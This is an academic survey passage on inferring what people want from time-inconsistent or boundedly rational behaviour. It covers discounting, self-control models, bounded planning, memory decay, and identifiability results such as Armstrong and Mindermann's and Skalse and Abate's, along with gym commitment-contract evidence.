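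These experiments test whether the model's inferences match those of human observers, not whether the inferences are correct. The walkers were invented, so they had no actual preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Effort and self-control

Peysakhovich's two-system model, in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, places the conflict within a single moment. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. Each has its own rewards, r₁ and r₂. System 1 suggests the action with the highest r₁, written a\*, and overriding the suggestion takes effort. The person picks the action with the highest value of

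r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a\*) − r₁(a)],

where ψ is the cost of control. The effort is therefore proportional to how much system 1's reward falls.

In the paper's example, someone on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 and the kale 0 for system 1, while the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 for system 2. Choosing the donut takes no effort, so its overall value is −1. Choosing the kale takes effort, which reduces its overall value to 1 − ψ. The person therefore takes the kale today if ψ is at most 2.

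Now suppose they are ordering for tomorrow. The two systems discount exponentially, with factors γ₁ and γ₂, and γ₁ is smaller because system 1 is less patient. The kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁ and the donut −γ₂, so they order the kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, this limit is 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 would eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow, but would want a donut again when tomorrow came. Each further day of delay multiplies the limit by γ₂/γ₁, which is 1.65. Four days ahead the limit is 14.8, so even a person who finds self-control very hard could order healthy food on Monday for Friday.

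This resembles the office worker's switch, but the model and discounting make different predictions about people who resist. With ψ = 1.5, a person takes the kale even when the donut is in front of them, but the effort of resisting lowers the kale's value to them from 1 to −0.5. They would pay to keep donuts out of the room even though they would never eat one, whereas a sophisticated discounter who was sure of refusing the donut would have no reason to pay. An observer who assumed that unused options are harmless would therefore misjudge what the person who pays wants.

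Longer plans are harder to model because the effort of a step depends on what system 1 stands to lose later. Peysakhovich considers two versions. In the naive version, effort is calculated as if the person will follow system 1 from the next step on. In the sophisticated version, it is calculated from what the person will actually do. Suppose that getting a donut requires saying yes twice, and the person would say no the second time. In the naive version, saying no the first time takes effort, because the donut counts as something they could still have had. In the sophisticated version it takes no effort, because they were never going to get the donut.

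The difference is visible on a grid with a donut, a kale smoothie and a walker with ψ = 5. In both versions, the walker detours around the donut on the way to the kale smoothie. The walker stays exactly one step away from the donut in the sophisticated version and much farther away in the naive version.

### What standard inference makes of the dieter

Peysakhovich tested standard inverse reinforcement learning by simulating many noisy walks from all over the grid and fitting a model of a rational person with one set of rewards. Even with plenty of data and the true discount factors, the fitted reward for donuts was positive. This is because walkers who start next to the donut eat it, which a rational person would do only if donuts had a positive reward. An assistant relying on this result would offer the walker a donut rather than nothing, though system 2's reward for the donut is −1.

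The adapted method keeps the same procedure but replaces the planner. For any guess at the two systems' rewards, it computes the values that combine system 2's rewards with the cost of control and converts them into choice probabilities with softmax. It then calculates how likely the observed walks are under those probabilities, and searches for the rewards that fit best. With the correct version of the model, the method correctly inferred that only system 1 likes donuts.

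Fitting the wrong version gave less reliable results. When the walks came from the naive version, fitting the sophisticated one still ranked the rewards correctly. But fitting the naive version to walks from the sophisticated one led to conclusions as wrong as those of the rational model. Which version describes people better is an open question, though Peysakhovich finds the naive one more plausible. The fitting was also difficult, because methods that improved a guess in small steps got stuck on very poor answers.

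All of this is simulation, and the assistant's advice is bad only if system 2's rewards are the person's true ones. But the result isn't due to a shortage of data, because the rational model assigns donuts a single reward, and no single reward fits walkers who avoided donuts from a distance and ate them up close.

### Inferring how much someone thought

The models so far explain switches by what people want at different moments or in different systems. An observer can instead assume that the wants stay fixed and infer how much thinking went into each choice. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) does this with an "inference budget", the number of planning steps a person takes before acting.

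The motivating example is a maze containing a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though that route is not longer. No set of rewards makes this behaviour optimal. Softmax noise doesn't explain it either, because in a softmax model the chance of an error depends on how much worse the wrong choice is, not on how hard the right one is to find. An agent who can look only a few moves ahead would behave this way. An observer who realised this could help by pointing out the first turn towards the orange star.

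Their model has two parts. At each decision, the person draws a budget b from a distribution that is characteristic of them, or of a group they belong to. They then plan for b steps and choose on the basis of what they have found. Since the observer doesn't see b, the model adds up the possibilities:

P(action) = Σ_b P(b | person) × P(action | rewards, b).

The observer looks for the rewards and the budget distribution that make the observed actions most likely.

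Running a planner separately for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues instead use anytime algorithms, which build each step on the last and can give an answer whenever they stop. A search that looks 20 moves ahead also produces the answers for 1 to 19 moves, so checking all 20 budgets takes about as much computation as checking the largest.

This can explain a switch in the gym example. Suppose that each time the person decides, they are equally likely to count one, two or three rewards. As before, they buy a membership only if they count all three, and once they have it, they go home only if they count one. The probability that they buy it and then don't exercise is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. A careful decision to join followed by a hurried one at the gym door looks just like naive discounting. The observer can still learn about the person's values, because someone who plans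 this way would buy the membership only if the benefit outweighed the fee and the effort of exercising, which total 17.

Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. It recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. They said the remaining errors probably came from mistakes about how much the agents valued each exit. So the method was better at inferring how far agents looked ahead than what they wanted, even though the data came from the same model it was fitting.

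One test on human data used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. Someone who sees two purplish colours might call the bluer one "blue", because "purple" would be ambiguous. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about the other player. In data from 948 games, the method inferred that the weakest players described colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes allowed for how the listener would interpret them. Inferring the budget didn't help much with prediction. Splitting players by skill gave an accuracy of 84.0%, against 83.9% for a softmax version, and splitting the games by difficulty gave 82.7% against 83.5%.

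In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in slower games. This pattern would be hard to explain if the budgets measured only noise in players' choices. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a competing model that varied how far players departed from their habitual moves. However, the researchers could assume that the players were trying to win, and they estimated the value of positions separately before fitting the budgets. The chess results therefore support the idea that behaviour reveals how much people think, but they don't test whether knowing this improves inferences about what people want.

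### Goals behind failed plans

People often plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning this way. Each time the agent needs a plan, it draws a search budget at random and explores possible future states until the budget runs out. The search is partly random but favours states that seem close to the goal and easy to reach. The agent then follows the partial plan towards the last state it explored, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. With the settings used in most of the experiments, it examines 38 states on average before stopping.

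The main test is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that wants a gem behind two doors may walk towards it with one key, discover that it needs another, and turn back. It may also use up its only key on the first door and get stuck.

An exact calculation would have to consider every plan the agent might have formed for every goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS:

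1. Create a set of guesses, each consisting of a possible goal and a plan that is still empty.
2. When the agent moves, extend any plan that doesn't yet cover this step by running the bounded planner for the guessed goal.
3. Give more weight to the guesses that predicted the move.
4. If a few guesses have nearly all the weight, copy them and drop the rest. Then vary some of them, either by trying a goal near the agent's current position or by replanning from the point where the guess went wrong.
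5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning has to solve the whole problem for every goal before it can interpret the first move. SIPS plans only as far ahead as it assumes the agent has planned, so it is much faster on large problems. In the gem maze it took about 0.9 seconds per move, compared with 154 seconds for the standard method.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared how often each method ranked the true goal first once the agent was three-quarters of the way through:

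| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Standard method | Standard method, shown the paths in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method's worst scores are the same as guessing because it hadn't finished its calculations. In the last column, it avoids this problem because it is given the states that matter in advance, which wouldn't be possible in practice. That version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did, though usually with less confidence. So the table is better evidence that SIPS is efficient than that its model of planning is right. Also, the imperfect paths came from the same planner that SIPS assumes. On paths from five real people, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79% of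 the time in the gem maze and 73% with the blocks.

The better evidence for the planner comes from a comparison with human observers. In a pilot with eight people and ten paths, SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, against 0.51 for the standard method with advance knowledge. When the agent turned back for a second key, people quickly worked out which gem it was trying to reach. The standard method's probabilities shifted slowly, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly ordinary random error.

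According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), reviewers were mainly concerned that the method assumes actions have predictable effects and that it assumes the observer knows the agent's planning strategy. The second assumption matters more for interpreting people, because nobody knows their strategies in detail. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested mismatched strategies, accuracy sometimes fell sharply, as it did from 87% to 43% for agents that were spelling words and judged much more crudely how close they were to their goal.

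### Slips, bad plans and confused goals

Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back probably made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop has more likely forgotten their keys. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* to show that people distinguish between kinds of mistake, and they extend the model of partial planning to do the same. Their agent can carry out an action it didn't intend, fail to plan far enough ahead, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

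They tested it on people who watched animations and said which goal the agent was pursuing, and who were paid more for accurate answers. In the gem maze, one agent wanted the red gem but used a key on the first of two doors without collecting the other keys, so it could never get through the second. The 18 participants whose answers counted recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door. The standard softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem as the agent's goal, since that was the only gem still within reach and the model in effect assumes that people don't want what they have made impossible for themselves.

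In the second experiment, an agent meant to spell "pear" with lettered blocks but stacked "paer". The 27 participants identified the intended word as soon as all four letters were in place. The softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the animations, the full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. The full model did not always do best; for example, simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were slips.

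Participants could identify the goal without identifying the mistake. When asked about mistakes afterwards, they noticed 81% of them in the maze and 70% with the blocks, but correctly described slips only 20% of the time. An observer may therefore be right about someone's goal but wrong about why they made a mistake.

### Whether the goal can change

Jacob and colleagues' model lets the budget vary between decisions but keeps the rewards fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model draws the goal once, at the start, and never changes it. If the office worker stopped caring about healthy eating halfway through the week, neither model could represent this, and poor planning would be the only available explanation for the change in behaviour.

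Alanqary and colleagues come closer with an agent that, at every step, has a small chance of replacing its original goal with a confused version or, if already confused, of returning to the original. But the observer always tries to infer the original goal, so the model treats any departure from it as an error. A person whose values had permanently changed would look like someone who never noticed their mistake.

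The models that Baker and colleagues used for the woman who turned round in the street let goals change but put no limits on planning. Letting rewards change is easy, but a model can then fit any sequence of choices. An observer could say that the worker chose fruit on Monday and chocolate on Friday because he valued fruit more on Monday and chocolate more on Friday, but this explains very little.

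*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem. It allows rewards to vary over time, which adds a new source of ambiguity at every step, and reduces the ambiguity by favouring explanations in which the rewards change as few times as possible. This seems sensible for the worker. If they order fruit until March and chocolate from then on, one change is enough to explain their choices. If each week for ten weeks they order fruit and then take chocolate, a reward that tracked their choices would have to change 19 times. An observer who expects values to change rarely would look for another explanation, such as discounting, that accounts for the whole pattern with fixed values.

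Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier models of imperfect choice, including the one with the donut shop, also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. These models therefore don't suit someone who is still learning.

### People who forget

Forgetting can look like a change of mind too. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who choose sensibly given what they remember but whose memories decay. At each step, every memory of an important observation has a probability θ of disappearing. People then work out what is probably true from their remaining memories, and plan with their own forgetfulness in mind.

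The simulated person is in a T-shaped maze, where an object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms holds the reward. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, they spend longer looking. This helps because a single memory has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, while the chance that at least one of three separate memories lasts that long is 52%. At θ = 0.7, they set off, forget what they saw, and go back to check. With no memory, they guess without looking.

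Zhu and colleagues infer θ from the person's movements. Their method keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the person currently remembers. Each observed move shifts weight towards the guesses that predicted it. Tracking memory matters because an observer who ignored it might think that the person who goes back has changed their mind about the reward. In simulations, the average error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps. Some values were hard to tell apart at first. When the true value was 0.4, for example, 0.6 remained plausible for a while.

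They also trained a simulated assistant that could remind the person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them which way to go. It left people with good memories alone and mostly gave direct instructions to those who would forget a reminder before they could use it. It gave people in between more reminders, often just before they had to choose an arm. The assistant knew where the reward was, and the inference was given both the person's goal and the way their memory decays. The method therefore infers a limitation when the goal is known, which is the reverse of the usual problem. All the users were simulated, and Zhu and colleagues accept that real memory is probably more complicated.

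### Wider choices of goals and models

Most of these methods choose between a few goals that researchers listed in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead uses the agent's actions so far to suggest goals, then tests them with a bounded planner. For instance, when an agent puts the letter i on top of n, "pink" becomes a candidate. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a robot task as a short computer program, which can include the order of the steps and physical constraints. It assumes that the demonstrator planned imperfectly.

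The observer also has to decide what the model of the person should contain. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this by proposing a set of mental variables, such as beliefs and goals, and adjusting it to suit the question. The choice of variables affects how the observer explains why a person switches choices. If the model leaves out forgetting, the observer will have to attribute a forgetful person's behaviour to something else, quite possibly their values.

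*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for the environments in which a person's actions would reveal the most about how they plan. In the gym example, offering someone a membership shows whether they count three rewards or fewer than three, but not whether they count one or two. Giving them a membership and seeing whether they exercise distinguishes one from two. An observer who could arrange both situations would therefore learn the person's planning depth from two choices, provided that the depth stayed the same and the observer already knew how much the person valued exercise.

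## What behaviour alone cannot settle

An observer who could watch the office worker forever, with every possible menu, would know exactly what the worker does on Mondays and Fridays, but might still not know what the worker wants. Preferences are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one set of preferences. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every utility leaves all the rankings the same, so a helper doesn't need to know the scale. Other ambiguities change what a helper should do.

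### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which is what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and limits. An observer sees only the choices, so any pair of reward function and planner that would produce them is a possible description of the person.

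Three such pairs fit a worker who always orders fruit and then takes chocolate:

| What the worker wants | How the worker chooses |
| --- | --- |
| To order fruit on Monday and take chocolate on Friday | Does whatever they want most at that moment |
| To order chocolate on Monday and take fruit on Friday | Does whatever they want least at that moment |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed rule: order fruit, take chocolate |

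All three pairs predict the worker's choices perfectly. Watching the worker in new situations doesn't help us choose between them, because we can extend each pair to fit whatever the worker does there. In general, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

This leaves a helper with no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying an earlier theorem about agents that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever the helper does, it will fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits everything the observer has seen.

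### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The argument goes as follows:

1. Given any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour, a short program can run the planner on the rewards and reproduce the behaviour. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
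2. A short program can also turn the behaviour into any of the pairs in the table. To get the top one, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the behaviour.
3. It follows that they are about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A reasonable explanation, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, contains a lot of information that the behaviour doesn't, such as which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. It is therefore more complex.
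5. An observer who prefers simple explanations will choose one of the pairs in the table over the reasonable one.

The first three steps depend on the programming language. They hold if the language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as picking the largest number from a list. They could fail in a language invented to express the reasonable explanation as a single symbol, but its inventor would have to know that explanation already.

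Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of human error would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary across cultures and individuals, and nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a reasonable explanation. So the explanation is plausibly complex, but it is less clear that the information is missing from the behaviour, since a person's full behaviour includes what they say about their own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that these self-assessments change with trivial things such as question order.

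A related result holds without step 4. The beta-delta worker from earlier, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, would make the same choices if every utility had its sign reversed and the worker always picked the option with the lowest total. On Monday fruit would be worth −67.3 and chocolate −62.3, so they would order fruit. On Friday fruit would be worth −115 and chocolate −145, so they would take chocolate. These two changes add almost nothing to the length of the program. An observer therefore has hardly any reason, on grounds of simplicity, to think that the worker likes both snacks rather than hating both and always choosing the worse one.

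Nobody would take the second possibility seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. The methods in the previous section make them too. For example, before seeing any choices, an observer who considers only exponential and hyperbolic discounters has ruled out people who seek the worst outcome.

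Excluding such people still leaves much unsettled. Strack and Taubinsky's theorem shows that taste shocks can explain almost any switch, even if the observer assumes that the person is perfectly consistent.

### When the observer knows how the person discounts

Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour leaves a person's rewards ambiguous even when the observer knows the person's exact discount function, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive or sophisticated.

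The ambiguity arises because softmax choice depends only on the differences between the options' values. If the value of every option at some decision rises by 2, the person chooses exactly as before. Their earlier choices can also stay the same if the reward for reaching that decision falls by the right amount. Such changes are called potential shaping. Two reward functions differ by potential shaping if, in each state, the values of all the available actions differ by the same amount, which can vary from state to state. Skalse and Abate define one version using the values a naive agent would calculate, and another using those a sophisticated agent would calculate.

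Suppose a person gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t), and one of the actions open to them now leads to a final decision at the next step. If the reward of this action falls by 1 and the reward of every option at the final decision rises by 2, neither choice changes. The final decision stays the same because all its options gain equally, and the first choice stays the same because the action's value changes by −1 + 2/2 = 0. For an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9, however, the action's value rises by −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. If the action was previously worse than the alternative by less than 0.8, it is now better.

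A larger change of this kind can reverse the advice a helper should give. In the gym example, raise the reward of buying by 12, and lower both options at the gym by 24:

| | Original person | Altered person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | 11 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −40 |
| Reward for going home from the gym | 0 | −24 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
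| Hyperbolic value of joining and exercising, from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic value of joining and going home, from the start | −1 | −1 |
| Hyperbolic advantage of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Exponential value of joining and exercising, from the start | 8.9 | −0.7 |

The altered person loves signing up and hates being at the gym, whether or not they exercise. If both people discount hyperbolically, they behave identically. Both tend to join and then go home if they are naive, and to stay away if they are sophisticated. But a helper guided by what each person would choose with steady, patient discounting should get the original person to exercise and keep the altered person out of the gym.

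This is a problem for O'Donoghue and Rabin's proposal to judge welfare by setting β to 1. An observer might know β exactly and still be unable to work out what the person would do if β were 1.

Skalse and Abate's theorems make this general:

- For naive and sophisticated people who choose by softmax, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by the matching kind of potential shaping. This holds for any discount function, as long as the decision process always ends within a fixed number of steps.
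- Take any two discount functions that differ at some delay short enough to matter. There is an environment in which every reward function has a rival that produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other.
- If the two functions differ in the weight they give to the very next step, such rivals exist in almost every environment. The only requirement is that at some point the person's action affects the chance of reaching some later state in which they have yet to act.

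The last two results also cover resolute agents. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which reward functions fit a resolute agent's behaviour.

The choices of exponential discounters leave the same kind of ambiguity, but it is harmless if the helper plans with the person's own discount factor, because the changes cancel out for the helper as well. The ambiguity causes problems when we use the choices of a person who discounts in one way to infer what they would do if they discounted in another.

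The theorems guarantee that a rival reward function exists, but it may be implausible. In the gym example, the reward for buying would have to rise by at least about 11 to change the exponential discounter's best plan. An observer confident that nobody enjoys signing up that much could still give the right advice.

### Watching the person somewhere else

The observer might also learn more by changing the situation. Suppose the gym is closed for one period after the person joins, so that exercise comes two steps after joining and the benefit three. The full plan is now worth −1 − 16/3 + 30/4 = 1.17 to the original person and 11 − 40/3 + 30/4 = 5.17 to the altered person. If both are naive and α = 1, the original person joins 76% of the time and the altered person 99%. An observer who saw their choices at both gyms could tell the two people apart.

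Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on combining environments in this way, though that work assumes exponential discounting. The approach depends on the person planning the same way in both places. It doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unrestricted planner could treat each gym differently.

### Plans that leave no trace

Observers usually don't know whether someone is naive or sophisticated, and this can be hard to learn from ordinary records. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that a plan the person abandons never appears in a record of what they did. A bank statement shows what someone spent in March, but not what they had planned in January to spend that month.

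Economists have tried to test for present bias using spending alone. Blow, Browning and Crawford check whether some combination of β, δ and a utility function satisfies the equations that a sophisticated beta-delta discounter's spending should obey. A similar test for exponential discounting is exact, meaning that spending passes if and only if some exponential discounter would have chosen it. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that some spending passes the beta-delta test even though no sophisticated beta-delta discounter would choose it. With three periods and interest rates that are positive and falling, every pattern of spending passes. A household that passes may therefore not be present-biased.

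They don't have an exact test for data with only one record per household. They can give exact conditions for both naive and sophisticated behaviour if the observer can see the same person choose from several budgets, but such data is easier to get in a laboratory than from a survey.

### Learning how a person errs

An observer who has to make assumptions can try to make weak ones and learn the rest. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to imitate a person's planner, whatever its biases, and then search for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did. They assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also need to assume either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

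They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated agent in small mazes, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. To score each method, they planned with the rewards it had inferred and calculated how much of the best possible reward this would earn:

| Simulated agent | Assume it is optimal | Assume softmax noise | Learn from tasks with known rewards | Learn, starting from near-optimal planning |
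| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Sophisticated discounter with noise | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, and it worked much better for noisy discounters when the observer knew some of the rewards.

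The assumptions were essential. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without first setting the planner near optimal, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behaviour better. For the naive discounter, it correctly predicted 71.1% of moves in new mazes, compared with 61.8% for the version that started near optimal. We would expect this gap between predicting choices and inferring wants from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

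Shah and colleagues are cautious about their results. The network only approximates planning, which makes inference less accurate when the agent is optimal. The learned planners scored about 87% in that case, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner. But the exact planner scored only 8.7% when the agent's choices were noisy, so exact planning helps only if the model is right in other ways.

It is also unclear how the method would work with people. Someone may plan their meals quite differently from their savings, and Shah and colleagues accept that biases probably vary between tasks. Learning from known rewards also requires the observer to know what a person wants in some situations, which is easy for a simulated agent but hard for a real person such as a smoker.

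### Mistakes can be informative

A bias can sometimes make preferences easier to infer. Suppose the observer knows everything about the beta-delta worker except how much they value the benefit that fruit brings the next day. Ordering fruit on Monday shows that this benefit is worth more than 183, and taking chocolate on Friday shows that it is worth less than 267. If a consistent worker with δ = 0.9 took fruit both times, the observer would learn only that the benefit is worth more than 183.

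Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that this can happen quite generally. They simulated a driver joining a lane of traffic, with four possible sets of preferences that differed, for example, in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences. A driver who planned three steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. An observer learned almost nothing about the preferences of the driver who planned seven steps ahead (0.004 on a scale where 1.386 would identify them completely), but about half of what there was to learn about those of the driver who planned three steps ahead (0.696).

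Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated problems. Given enough data, seven of these made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Noise can help because a noisy person's error rate shows how much better one option is than another, while a perfect maximiser's choices show only which is better.

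Inferring what a person wants from their choices requires the right model of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because there is no independent record of what real people want against which to check the inferred preferences.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expects to finish in two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

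Errors like this can be worse than not inferring anything. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who treated systematically biased agents as merely noisy sometimes reached conclusions less accurate than their starting guess. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, assuming that a noisy agent was optimal scored 8.5%, while correctly assuming noise scored 90.7%. But the observer's model of the bias didn't have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew a person was short-sighted, but had the wrong degree or form of short-sightedness, usually did better than one who assumed noise.

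It is less clear how much harm a small error in the model can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can do a lot when people choose from a continuous range, such as steering angles. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose rewards the observer estimates with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is contrived, however, because they differ from the model only at the exact actions that happen to be in the data.

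Hong and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the average gap between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. The condition requires that as a reward rises, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. (The full condition is stronger and applies to the logarithms of the choice probabilities.) Some simple navigation problems violate it. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the rewards.

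Two papers by Skalse and Abate give more reason to worry about discounting. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they find that nearly all models of behaviour are sensitive to a wrong discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a model is not robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, if potential shaping doesn't affect the behaviour it predicts. By contrast, the softmax model is robust to any error in the noise parameter, because such an error only multiplies all the utilities by the same factor.

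To see why discounting is different, suppose the observer believes δ is 0.9 when it is really 0.89. They think a loss of 90 now and a gain of 100 at the next step cancel out, so they can't tell whether the person's rewards include this pair. To the person, the pair is worth −90 + 89 = −1. That error is small, but the observer also couldn't detect a pair a hundred times larger, which would be worth −100 to the person.

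The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of rewards fits best. Their condition on choice probabilities also rules out potential shaping, which changes the rewards without changing any choice. An observer who assumes a slightly wrong discount function can rely on the optimistic result only if they have another reason to exclude other rewards that fit equally well, such as knowing roughly how large the person's rewards could be.

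## Evidence that separates the explanations

Behaviour can't settle what someone wants unless the observer makes assumptions. But an observer who has narrowed the explanations to a few plausible ones can look for things that people would do differently under each. The office worker's fruit order and Friday chocolate fit all the explanations below, while five further observations should help to separate them:

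| | Discounting | Hasty choice on Friday | Taste shock | Lasting change of values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On Monday, agrees to have Friday's chocolate removed | Only if sophisticated | Only if they expect to be hasty | No | Only if they see it coming |
| Takes fruit after having to wait before choosing | No | Often | If the craving passes | No |
| Takes chocolate more often when distracted on Friday | No | Yes | No | No |
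| Follows advice to take fruit | No | Often | Seldom | No |
| Orders fruit again the next week | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These are tendencies, and each has exceptions.

### Offering a commitment

Economists have mostly looked for self-control problems by offering people commitments. Refusing a commitment is weak evidence that someone has no such problem, because naive discounters refuse too. Accepting seems to be stronger evidence that they have one, since it is hard to see why anyone else would give up an option for nothing.

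Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited at least 8 times in the next four weeks, and then made the same choice with thresholds of 12 and 16 visits. The conditional payment can never be larger, so its only attraction is that it gives people a reason to go. At the 8-visit threshold, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16.

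Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid $80 only if people visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few gym members need help to go less often, yet between 27% and 34% chose these contracts. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. The researchers checked whether confusion between the two kinds of contract explained this and concluded that it didn't. They think that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, and that some may just like to say yes to an offer.

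Even a few mistakes matter when real demand is low. Suppose 5% of people want a contract, and everyone makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of people accept because they want the contract and 9.5% accept by mistake, so about two-thirds of those who accept don't want it.

Carrera and colleagues also measured awareness of self-control problems a second way. A consistent person who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. The money might lead to another visit or two, but the person would gain almost nothing from these because they were barely worth making. Anyone who values the extra dollar at much more than $8 is presumably glad that it will make them visit more. On average, participants valued this change at between $1.78 and $3.00 per additional visit, so many of them seem to have known that they would go less than they wanted to. However, people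 who scored higher on this measure were no more likely to take the contracts.

Some participants also received information about how often they had visited and a warning that members tend to overestimate their future visits. This made them more aware of their self-control problems but less likely to take a contract to visit more often.

This is less strange than it sounds, because people can't predict how hard each visit will be. Suppose a visit brings a later benefit worth $8 and costs between $0 and $10 in effort, with every amount equally likely. A contract adds a $2 penalty for staying at home. Judged in advance, a sophisticated discounter would gain the following on average each time they could visit:

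| | No contract | $2 penalty for not going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.8 | $3.07 | $2.80 |
| β = 0.5 | $2.40 | $1.75 |

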